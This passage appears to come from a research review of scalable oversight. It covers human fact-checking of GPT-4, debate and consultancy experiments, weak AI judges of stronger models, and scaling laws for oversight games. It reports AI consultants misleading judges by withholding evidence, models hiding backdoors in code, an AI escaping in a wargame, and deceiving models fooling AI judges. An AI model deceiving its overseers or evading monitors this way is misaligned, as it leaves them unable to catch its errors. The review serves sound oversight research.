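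On average, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, whether the answer was right or wrong. Recchia and colleagues show the rise for wrong answers on a graph but don't give a figure for it. They do report that, in the group without guidance, the odds people gave to GPT-4's answer grew by about twice as large a factor when the answer was right. For instance, if the odds on a right answer quadrupled, the odds on a wrong one would double. People could therefore tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but usually not well enough to reject the wrong ones.

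Averaged over all questions, unguided participants roughly doubled the odds they gave to the correct option between reading GPT-4's answer and finishing their research. But GPT-4 was right three times out of four, so someone who simply became surer of its answers would also have improved on this measure.

Participants' explanations suggest why people accepted a wrong answer after 20 minutes of checking. One person, who had used all the research questions on a medical case, wrote that no information "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the answer must be correct. Another, stuck on a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided." Recchia and colleagues call the general pattern confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that fits existing beliefs.

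Failing to find a flaw in an answer is good evidence that the answer is right only if the search would probably have found one. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and an expert would find the flaw in a wrong answer nine times out of ten. If the expert finds nothing, that chance rises to about 97%. A non-expert who would find the flaw only one time in ten, and who also finds nothing, should become only slightly more confident, going from 75% to 77%. The participants seem to have treated their own searches as closer to the expert's.

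Here the overseer's lack of knowledge makes the flaw harder to find and makes it harder to judge how much weight to give a search that finds nothing. Both effects can occur even when GPT-4 doesn't know the right answer, and it had chosen the wrong answer on twelve of the questions.

Better research questions might have helped more. For the twelve wrong answers, Recchia and colleagues asked experts which of the suggested questions would probably lead a non-expert toward the truth. The experts picked 39% of the questions, and only 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. A participant who worked through the list in order could easily have spent the 20 minutes confirming points that were not in doubt.

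A bonus for correct answers did not remove the bias either. Recchia and colleagues ran the experiment in two waves and offered the 39 people in the second wave $15 for each correct answer. In the first wave, the guided group did slightly worse than the unguided group, at 72% against 74%. That difference disappeared in the second wave, but the researchers still found that confidence in wrong answers rose. They had changed the instructions as well as the pay, so comparing the waves cannot show what effect the bonus had.

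### People who never saw the model's answer

Recchia and colleagues also gave the 48 questions to ten people who used web search alone and never saw GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, essentially the same as the people who had seen the answers, but their individual scores were much more spread out. The best two scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, while the worst two scored 50.0% and 58.3%.

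| Group | Average accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% | – |
| Web search only (10 people) | 73% | 12 points |
| GPT-4's answer, then web search | 74% | 4 points |
| GPT-4's answer and research questions, then web search | 73% | 6 points |

The standard deviation measures how far individual scores typically lie from the average. If everyone had deferred to GPT-4 on every question, they would all have scored 75%, with a standard deviation of zero. The small spread among people who saw its answers suggests that they mostly followed it. Doing so would have helped the weakest researchers avoid their own mistakes, but it would also have kept the strongest from correcting GPT-4's.

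This is weak evidence because the group had only ten people. The researchers had not planned the group in advance and added it outside the randomised experiment, so its members may have differed from the others in skill or effort. Still, it would be surprising for two of the ten to beat all 106 of the others if seeing GPT-4's answer made no difference.

The freelancers seem to have missed GPT-4's errors more because they were willing to follow an answer they had already seen than because GPT-4 had a large advantage in knowledge. Without GPT-4's help, people like them with a search engine and 20 minutes did nearly as well as GPT-4 on these questions, on average. On GPQA, by contrast, non-experts remained far behind experts even with web access.

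Professional experience in law or medicine made no detectable difference to people's scores. Expertise might still have offered some protection, but the experiment was not well suited to showing it, because few participants had such experience and the analysis measured its effect across all 48 questions together. The questions on surgery and Lojban would have diluted a lawyer's advantage on hearsay.

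Recchia and colleagues hoped that a model could learn from the two best researchers. They turned 72 of the pair's screen recordings into written records of the pages they had visited and read, and trained GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to produce similar records. It then generated imitation research for 362 new questions on medicine and Lojban, but its answers were no more accurate than when it answered the questions directly. The imitation searches did not use the real web, so the model could only draw on what it already knew, and the test provides little evidence about whether the method would work with real pages.

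### Checking an answer against its source

A freelancer researching hearsay has to find the right source, understand it and decide whether it applies. Checking is easier when people know which document should contain the answer, as those who searched the QuALITY stories did. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, studied this easier kind of checking by asking 162 people to check facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about protecting threatened animals. The articles were written for the general public, so participants needed no special training to follow them.

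Each participant judged 15 answers, about 30% of which were wrong. The researchers created the wrong answers by telling the model to make them plausible. For an article about the capercaillie, a large grouse, the correct answer for the study's location was Scotland and the wrong answer was Alberta, Canada. Other answers summarised threats to the animal or the study's main finding.

One group could open the full article. A second saw only the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording. A third saw an explanation written by an AI model but none of the article.

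| What people could see | Seconds per correct judgment | Overall accuracy | Answers accepted | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 26% |
| Three matching paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 60% |

The false positive rates can be calculated from the percentages of answers accepted and judged correctly. Out of every 100 answers, 30 were wrong. The explanation group accepted 86.5 and judged 80.8 correctly, so it must have accepted about 18 of the 30 wrong ones. The same calculation gives about 8 for people with the full article and 6 for people with the paragraphs.

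Irons and colleagues found no reliable difference in overall accuracy among the three groups. The explanation group accepted more wrong answers than the paragraph group, but mostly made up for this by accepting nearly all the right ones, while the paragraph group rejected about one right answer in six. The groups were also about equally confident in their judgments. A company that tracked only accuracy and user confidence could switch from source paragraphs to AI explanations, save time, and not notice that users were accepting three times as many wrong answers.

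The explanations were more like advocacy than checking. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and say whether it thought the answer was correct, but they instructed the explaining model to justify whatever answer it received. It sometimes objected to a false answer anyway, and the researchers left those objections in. The group therefore received something close to consultancy but believed it was reading an independent check. A model instructed to look for errors might have done much less harm.

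The effect appeared mainly in the more complicated answers. For short facts such as a location, the kind of support made no clear difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than people with the explanation, who accepted far more of what they saw. To check a summary, a reader has to combine facts from several parts of the article, and this is also where relying on a confident explanation saves the most effort.

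The explaining model, GPT-OSS-20B, was fairly small and did not need any knowledge beyond the article. The people who read its explanations still had less information than it did, because the experimenters withheld the article from them. The paragraph group also lacked the full text but caught most of the errors, so missing text alone does not explain the explanation group's results. Giving people an argument instead of the evidence seems to have made the difference.

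Even people who could open the full article accepted about a quarter of the wrong answers. The article contained everything they needed and any adult could follow it, so they probably didn't miss the errors for lack of specialist knowledge. They were paid $12 an hour and had no stake in the result, and professional checkers might well do better. But if an experiment finds that non-experts accept 60% of a knowledgeable model's errors, we can't attribute all of that to the knowledge gap, because some people would miss errors even when they could look up the answer.

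## Experiments with human judges of debates and one-sided arguments

When people check answers that a model has chosen itself, always agreeing can be a good strategy. In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, it would have worked about as well as 20 minutes of research. But in consultancy, half of the assigned answers are wrong, so a judge who always agrees scores 50%, no better than guessing.

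To do better, a judge has to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of the right answers and rejects 60% of the wrong ones. Each kind makes up half of the sessions, so the judge's accuracy is the average of the two, or 75%.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, call consultancy a worst-case version of training on human approval. A model that learns from approval may gradually learn to give answers that only sound true, but a consultant with a false answer has to defend it from the start. Ordinary users face a milder problem, because the assistants they use are wrong much less than half the time. But users have less reason to be suspicious, so they might accept a larger share of the errors than a judge who knows how the experiment works.

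### Hiding a text or choosing an unfamiliar subject

Consultancy tests oversight only if the judge knows less than the consultant. Many researchers create this gap by asking about a short story that the consultant or debaters can read and the judge cannot. The stories are fiction, so general knowledge is little help. Other researchers choose a real subject that the judge knows little about and let the model rely on what it has learned.

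When the story is hidden from the judge, the model has a complete but narrow advantage. All the relevant facts are in a few thousand words, and software can confirm that a quotation is genuine. A model's knowledge of medicine, by contrast, comes from a vast number of documents, and it usually can't identify the page where it learned a particular fact. Experiments on unfamiliar subjects therefore come closer to testing broad factual knowledge, but they are harder to control because judges already have beliefs about the subjects.

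Texts hidden from the judge became popular partly because early debating models were poor at defending false answers to exam questions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports that such models would often concede or admit the flaws in their own arguments. A long story, by contrast, contains enough ambiguous passages to support either side. When the researchers tried the science questions in GPQA, they had the impression that the debaters didn't know enough to build a persuasive argument, so the judge learned nothing useful. A model apparently needs a fair amount of knowledge before its arguments can inform or mislead a judge.

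### Judges who had not read the story

In the first of these studies, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about QuALITY stories and to support each argument with up to three short excerpts. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds to read what they could of each story. They did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the excerpts. Adding the arguments did not help.

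Neither side could reply to the other in that experiment. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added rebuttals and gave a selected group of judges five minutes. These judges answered correctly 74.8% of the time with only the story and excerpts, and 72.2% of the time when they also read the arguments and rebuttals. The difference could easily be due to chance. The judges may have had little need for the debaters because they could consult the text themselves.

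Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, to take turns as debaters, consultants and judges. The judge could not read the text and saw only the arguments and any quotations that the software had confirmed. The judge could also ask questions and decided when to stop. In other sessions, GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants.

| Who argued | Accuracy under debate | Accuracy under consultancy | False positive rate under consultancy |
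|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% | 40% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | 13% |

When people argued, judges were ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. When GPT-4 argued, there was no detectable difference between the two, apparently because it was a poor liar. Like the human consultants, GPT-4 could read the whole story, but it quoted less than half as much as they did and often repeated itself. Judges were more accurate when it defended a wrong answer (87%) than a right one (74%), because they noticed its clumsy lies but were left in doubt by its unconvincing honest arguments.

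The human consultants got three times as many false answers accepted as GPT-4 did with the same advantage in information. Some of this difference may come from GPT-4's training, which encouraged honesty and may have made it worse at lying than an equally capable model could be. The researchers also collected the sessions over several months with a changing group of people, so differences in timing or participants could have affected the comparison.

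The human consultants deceived judges largely by leaving out evidence. In 52% of the consultancies where the judge chose wrongly, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the false answer. Consultants quoted more of the story on average (5.8%, compared with 3.5% in debates), but they could choose passages that suited their answer. This is the same selective disclosure as in the drug-trial example. In debates, an opponent helped as the theory predicts, by producing what the other side had left out.

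In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence when it was needed. Judges also contributed to a third of the errors by ending the debate after one round or immediately after changing their minds, before anyone could answer the latest argument. Michael and colleagues therefore expected debate to work better as debaters became more skilled, and consultancy to work worse.

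### More persuasive consultants and debaters

Khan and colleagues tested that prediction with AI models. To make a model more persuasive, they had it write up to 32 versions of an argument and used a second model to choose the most convincing one. The second model had no access to the story, so it could assess only how each version would look to someone in the judge's position. This method, called best-of-N sampling, improves the argument without giving the first model any more knowledge.

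With an AI judge, more persuasive consultants, who argued unopposed, made the judge less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made it more accurate. In consultancy, choosing the best version of each argument helped defenders of wrong answers more than defenders of right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that training had already made the models good at defending true answers, leaving more room for improvement in defending false ones. In debate, the debater with the right answer gained more from this selection.

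The researchers then tested 21 people, whom they had selected from 30 for consistent verdicts and good explanations.

| | People as judges | GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, did the arguing in these tests. When two weaker models argued instead, people were less accurate under debate, and their accuracy under consultancy depended less on whether the consultant was right. This fits the pattern with AI judges, but the weaker models probably also understood the stories less well, so persuasive skill was not the only difference.

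Judges can become more accurate as consultants become more skilled, as they did in the one-turn experiments of *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024).

Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all 161 wrong verdicts in their main human experiment. In 74% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had been unable to extract key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. Only 14% involved a judge who accepted the consultant's answer despite seeing no plausible evidence. Most of the judges who were fooled had looked for evidence, but when a consultant produced none against its own answer, they could not tell whether none existed or the consultant was hiding it.

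Much of the judges' accuracy in these debates came from verified quotations. Khan and colleagues checked this by giving an AI judge quotations alone, arguments alone, or both. It was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. The workers in Parrish and colleagues' study had also done best with excerpts and no arguments. Free-form argument seems to help the side with the wrong answer, because that side can use it to explain away an inconvenient passage or suggest a meaning the text doesn't support.

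Khan and colleagues warn that if debaters could not prove their quotations were genuine, the debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story. They add that stronger models may rely on knowledge from training that is hard to cite or verify with any tool. Both problems arise when a model argues about a subject that the judge doesn't know.

### COVID-19 claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge 121 claims about COVID-19. Everyone knew of the disease, but few would have known whether, for instance, talking can release droplets that stay in the air for eight to 14 minutes. The researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. GPT-4o argued the cases and could cite web pages that the researchers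 had collected, including misinformation to support false positions, but the judges could not read those pages.

Debate raised accuracy by about the same amount in both groups, from 64.2% to 71.1% among people with mainstream views and from 62.0% to 69.0% among sceptics. Rahman and colleagues emphasise less equal benefits of 15.2 and 4.7 percentage points, but those figures compare accuracy after debate with that after consultancy. The mainstream figure is large partly because consultancy lowered that group's accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%, whereas it raised sceptics' accuracy from 59.3% to 64.3%.

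Judges' average accuracy changed little with consultancy, going from 61.4% to 60.0%. Separating the sessions by whether the consultant was right shows two large effects that nearly cancel out. The figures below combine Rahman and colleagues' results for judges who initially agreed with the consultant and judges who initially disagreed.

| Consultant's position | Sessions | Judge right before | Judge right after |
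|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Wrong | 230 | 61% | 37% |

GPT-4o moved people away from the truth when it was wrong about as much as it moved them toward the truth when it was right. The false positive rate was 63%, and many of these judges had not initially believed the false answer. About half of the judges who started with the right answer gave it up when a consultant argued against it.

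When consultants argued for the wrong answer, people with mainstream views accepted it 71% of the time and sceptics 53%. The two groups had started with similar accuracy, so a difference in factual knowledge probably does not explain the gap. Sceptics may have been less willing to accept an AI system's word, but the researchers could not rule out chance as the reason the groups' accuracy differed under consultancy.

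The comparison between debate and consultancy probably makes debate look better than it is. All 68 participants did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then invited 51 of them to judge debates, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The seven-point gain from before to after debate does not depend on that comparison, but it was measured only in this more careful group.

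### Little-known science and technology

Carro and colleagues came closer to testing a broad gap in knowledge. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and the 3D printing of human organs, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since surpassed, argued both sides without a hidden text or a tool for verifying quotations. The researchers divided 507 people among five versions of the experiment and told them not to look anything up. Each person saw only one debate or consultancy.

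One debate concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States had banned them, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the government had paid for exploratory research and then given up because the idea wasn't viable. The honest debater cited Concorde, the British-French airliner that entered service in 1976. Its opponent said that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft for commercial use, adding, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who remembers Concorde can reject this immediately, but one who has never heard of it has to decide which model to believe.

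Before the debate, Carro and colleagues asked each person a general question, such as whether humans had ever built supersonic aircraft. They arranged for roughly half of the judges in each version to hold the false belief, discarding some responses at random where one belief was too common. The judges' starting accuracy therefore reflects this balancing rather than how much the public knows. Balancing the groups let the researchers count both the mistakes that debate corrected and the correct beliefs it overturned.

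| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58%, then 68% | 57%, then 73% |

Debate corrected almost five times as many people as it misled. Consultancy, in which people listened to a single consultant, changed more minds, but slightly more of them moved away from the truth than toward it. It also raised people's confidence by 16 points without making them more accurate.

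After debate, 39 of the 92 judges still chose the false statement. With a group this small, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so their 57.6% accuracy is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The nine-point difference between the final scores for debate and consultancy could also be chance. The direction in which judges changed their minds is better evidence that debate helped. Among those who began with the false general belief, accuracy rose substantially, from 20.0% to 44.4%, though most still chose the wrong answer.

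Combining several judges' verdicts helped more. Carro and colleagues took the verdicts that people had given individually after reading a debate, sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three, and calculated what each group would have decided by vote. With a simple majority, 62.5% of groups were right. Giving more weight to more confident judges raised this to 65.3%, compared with 45.8% before the debate. Some participants then discussed the debate with one another, but their accuracy hardly changed, going from 63.0% to 62.2%.

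Confidence was a weaker guide to accuracy in Carro and colleagues' experiment than in the hidden-text experiments. Khan and colleagues found that when people were at least 75% confident after a debate they had only read, they were right 94% of the time. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people that confident were right 74% of the time, so an overseer who accepted only confident verdicts would still accept many errors.

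### AI judges that already knew the facts

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges, most of which could already answer many of the questions correctly. Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, answered about 85% correctly before any argument. Its accuracy fell to 79% after debate, which could be due to chance, and to 77% after consultancy, which probably was not. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90% with debate, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, fell from 72% to 48%.

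Gemma's result shows that knowing the answer does not fully protect an overseer from being misled. The model at first picked the true statement nearly three times out of four, but it abandoned many of those answers after reading a debate in which one side defended the truth. It seems to have been unable to weigh the arguments, or to hold on to what it knew while reading them.

The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which would explain why it helped people but not most of the models. They note a similar result from Zachary Kenton and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that debate gave AI judges little advantage over answering directly unless the debaters had a text the judge could not see.

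Carro and colleagues also instructed some models to hold the false general belief. Debate then lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8%, whereas people with false beliefs had improved. The model may have been playing its role rather than failing to recognise the truth. The researchers told it to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change its mind if the debate gave it good enough reasons, and it could reasonably have put the first instruction ahead of the second.

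### The model's knowledge and its skill in arguing

The hidden-text experiments show that skill in arguing can make false answers harder to detect even when knowledge stays the same. GPT-4 and the student debaters had read the same kind of story, which the judges had not, but the false positive rate was 13% for GPT-4 and 40% for the students. The best-of-N results are stronger evidence because the same model wrote every version of an argument, and choosing the most persuasive version did not give the model any new knowledge.

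Judges were still at a disadvantage because they hadn't read the stories. People who could read the stories without a time limit answered 89% of similar questions correctly, while Khan and colleagues' judges answered 60% correctly without help. A consultant can hide a decisive passage only from someone who hasn't read it. Michael and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to draw out the truth when a question depends on a larger body of evidence, but experiments with short stories can't test this.

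None of these experiments increased a consultant's knowledge while keeping its skill constant. The supersonic debate suggests that on some questions, extra knowledge may be more useful to the honest side. Claude needed only a plausible story and an uninformed judge to deny that supersonic airliners had ever worked, but it needed the name of an aircraft and the date it entered service to refute that story. GPT-4o didn't have to rely on broad knowledge to defend false claims about COVID-19 either, because the researchers had given it misinformation to use. A judge who knew part of the subject would be harder to fool, so a liar might need much more knowledge to avoid an obvious mistake.

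Judges were still unreliable on unfamiliar subjects when an equally knowledgeable opponent argued the other side. With debate, people's accuracy reached 84% and 88% on the hidden stories, but only 70% on COVID-19 and 58% on little-known technology. One likely reason is that verified quotations gave the story judges some facts that neither side could fake. The story judges had also practised on many cases, whereas Carro and colleagues' participants saw one short debate, and about half of them began with a false belief. Repeating the technology debates with sources that judges could check would show how much of the difference comes from the missing evidence.

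## Experiments in which weaker models judge stronger ones

Experiments with human judges are slow and expensive, and researchers can't choose how much each participant knows. Many researchers therefore use a weaker AI model as the judge. Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers* explains that the weaker model stands in for people, and the stronger one for future models much smarter than people. Carro and colleagues needed 507 people to cover ten topics, whereas Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, made about five million calls to models on nine sets of questions.

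Researchers can also rerun the same questions with a stronger or weaker judge. This narrows or widens the overall gap in ability but, like other comparisons of larger and smaller models, rarely isolates the effect of knowledge. AI judges may also have learned the same mistakes as the models they check, because they learned from much of the same text, a problem human judges mostly avoid.

### Blind spots that the judge shares

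Suppose a model answers 100 two-choice questions and gets 10 wrong. The judge would also get 10 wrong, and it accepts only the answers it would have given.

| | Unrelated mistakes | Mostly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Questions both get wrong | 1 | 8 |
| Model's errors the judge catches | 9 | 2 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 80% |
| Questions on which they agree | 82 | 96 |

The judge is 90% accurate in both columns, but when it shares most of the model's mistakes it catches only two of the ten errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap by comparing how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance. Here they would agree on 82 questions by chance. The models in the second column agree on 96, which is (96 − 82) / (100 − 82), or 78%, of the possible agreement beyond chance. The full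 measure also accounts for how confident the models are and whether they choose the same wrong answer.

The researchers then had nine AI judges mark other models' answers as right or wrong, using only the judges' own knowledge. The judges gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions, compared with the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

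Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern and finds that models from the same developer share more mistakes. Besides shared training text, another possible reason is that accurate models avoid the easy mistakes, and some of the questions they still get wrong may have one wrong answer that is especially close to being right.

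Using a different kind of AI judge doesn't necessarily help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically to make decisions and found that the two kinds tended to make the same errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that looking for contradictions doesn't help either when the shared errors are consistent with one another.

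An AI judge probably has different blind spots from a person, so it may miss errors that a person would catch. It may also catch errors that a non-expert would miss, because it knows more. Its false positive rate could therefore be higher or lower than a person's.

### Larger models as writers and critics

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) is an early study of how detection changes with model size. The researchers trained five OpenAI models of varying ability to write short summaries of some aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting, and to write critiques pointing out flaws in summaries. They then paid people to look for flaws in the summaries and rate the critiques.

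People found nothing to criticize in under 15% of the weakest models' summaries, compared with over 30% of the best models'. This could just mean that better models make fewer mistakes. To test whether the remaining mistakes were also harder to spot, the researchers looked only at summaries in which people had found a flaw. They paired writer and critic models of different sizes and measured how often the critic wrote a helpful critique. Larger models' flawed summaries were harder to criticize, but larger models were also better critics.

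Whether errors become harder to detect as models grow more able then depends on which of the two improves faster. For example, a small critic might find a real flaw in 50% of a small model's flawed summaries, but in only 35% of a large model's. If a large critic finds a real flaw in 60% of the large model's flawed summaries, an overseer who always uses the model as its own critic will catch a larger share of errors as models grow. If the large critic finds a real flaw in only 45%, the overseer will catch a smaller share, even though the large critic is better than the small one.

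In the experiment, the ability to criticize improved faster, but Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think this would always happen. Their results on four artificial tasks, including addition and logic puzzles, were less clear. They had also trained the critics on more examples of flaws in larger models' summaries, though they thought this made little difference.

Critiques also helped people find flaws. Some participants wrote summaries with a flaw meant to be hard to notice. Other participants found the intended flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with a model's critiques. They could consult the passage being summarized, so a lack of specialist knowledge does not explain the flaws they missed.

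A critic is useful only if it can put the problem into words. Saunders and colleagues tested whether models can do this. They had models choose the better of two summaries, either by estimating directly whether each contained a flaw or by using written critiques that people had checked. The direct estimates led to better choices, and this advantage did not shrink in larger models. The models apparently had knowledge that they failed to express as critiques, although the estimates may have relied partly on clues such as writing style. Even an honest model that knows more may therefore fail to show its overseer what is wrong.

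### When the judge lacks a text and when it lacks ability

Kenton and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, argue before four AI judges. In three of their nine sets of questions, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Five other sets, covering subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, had no hidden text, so any advantage the debaters had came from knowing more or reasoning better than the judge. The remaining set used images.

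Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all three kinds of question. But consultancy is a weak baseline when the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who answers alone is a more demanding comparison.

| Judge | Effect of debate with a hidden text | Effect of debate without one |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No improvement | Less accurate |
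| GPT-3.5 | More accurate | Slightly more accurate |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | More accurate | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same as the debaters) | More accurate | Less accurate |

Debaters can give a judge information it lacks by quoting the missing text, though every judge did better when it could read the text itself. Making up for a judge's lack of ability is harder, because the judge still has to follow the argument. When Kenton and colleagues examined 12 logic debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, they traced 11 of the errors to the judge's own faulty logic. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not use that information.

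The researchers also reviewed 12 wrong verdicts on questions about common misconceptions. Half of these questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater had picked an interpretation that favored its side. Only one debate depended on a fact that the judge could not have checked without an outside source. This isn't strong evidence that factual knowledge matters little, because the judge and the debaters were the same model and knew the same things.

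Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy, which is closer to ordinary use because the consultant argues for the answer it prefers. That answer was right for 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of those without one and 71% of those with images. The judge was about as convinced when the consultant was wrong as when it was right. In a version of debate where an opponent argued against the model's preferred answer, judges rejected far more of the wrong answers, but also somewhat more of the right ones.

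Overall accuracy can hide this improvement. If 84 of 100 answers are right and a judge under consultancy accepts 90% of both right and wrong answers, the judge is 77% accurate and accepts about 14 wrong answers. If an opponent's objections lower acceptance to 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, accuracy falls to 75%, but the judge accepts only 8 wrong answers. On the questions with a hidden text, Kenton and colleagues found higher overall accuracy under open consultancy than under this kind of debate.

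They also found that judges were fooled more often by wrong answers the consultant had chosen than by those the researchers had assigned. Their explanation is that a strong model gets harder questions wrong, and those questions are also hard for the judge. If so, the remaining errors are the ones the overseer is least able to recognise, as in the calculation about deference.

### Rating overseers in four games

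Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how quickly oversight fails as the gap in general ability grows. They had models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As a group of villagers, identify and vote out a hidden killer | 13.5% |
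| Debate | Choose the correct side after hearing two debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice that a program contains a hidden malfunction | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

The estimates rely on Elo ratings, a system from chess that converts wins and losses into scores. The researchers first had models of different strengths play each other and recorded how often each overseer won. They then gave every model one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, choosing the ratings that best matched the results under this formula:

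Overseer's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

The overseer has a 50% chance when the ratings are equal and about a 9% chance when its rating is 400 points lower.

Engels and colleagues then compared these game ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. For each role, they fitted a line showing how much skill at the game rises with general ability. They used these lines to estimate the overseer's chances of winning against opponents of any strength.

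The 400-point gap in the table is a difference in general ratings. The estimates also allow for a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each work 70% of the time would both succeed only 49% of the time. The researchers used whichever number of steps gave the best overall chance of success.

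On the Wargames curve, even the best chain would succeed only 9.4% of the time at a 400-point gap. The success rate for Debate is 51.7%, only 1.7 percentage points higher than a judge would achieve by choosing a side at random. In the other games, an overseer acting at random would almost never win.

These figures are also rough because the general ratings of the tested models spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so an estimate for a 400-point gap assumes that the lines continue beyond the data. A Chatbot Arena rating measures how much people like a model's answers, which depends on style and reasoning as well as knowledge.

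The lines show stronger models becoming better at avoiding detection in only some of the games. In Debate and Wargames, stronger overseers did better, but stronger opponents did hardly any better than weaker ones. In Mafia, both roles improved with general ability, but overseers improved faster. Opponents gained more from general ability than overseers did only in Backdoor Code.

Even there, stronger models' working backdoors were no more likely to escape notice than weaker models'. Stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, so an overseer could miss more backdoors in total without any single one being harder to detect.

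In *FormalJudge* (2026), by contrast, AI judges became less accurate at detecting deception by other AI models as the deceiving model grew, and smaller judges did worse than larger ones. Asking the judges to reason step by step did not reliably help, because the false accounts were coherent. One possible reason this differs from the backdoor result is that a backdoor has to be in the code the judge reads, whereas a false account can leave out the evidence against it.

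In the proposed remedy, the judge extracted only individual facts, and a logic program worked out what they implied. Accuracy then stayed above 90% for deceiving models of every size, including one about ten times larger than the smallest judge.

### When a critic helps a weak judge

Whether debate helps a judge seems to depend on how the judge compares with the critic and how it uses the criticism. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and grid-pattern puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, and the same model, acting as critic, decided whether to agree with it. A weaker judge then labeled the answer right or wrong. Developers could use such labels as rewards in training.

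The researchers compared this with open consultancy. They scored the judge on how well it identified both right and wrong answers. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often it had checked the answer for itself before reaching a correct verdict.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain in score from debate | Judge checked for itself: consultancy, then debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100%, then 100% |
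| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88%, then 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99%, then 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | No clear gain | 82%, then 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | No clear gain | 67%, then 53% |

In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated its objections as claims to test. Debate lowered these judges' false positive rates by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge working alone. Those judges also checked less when a critic was present and tended to summarize the critic's output instead.

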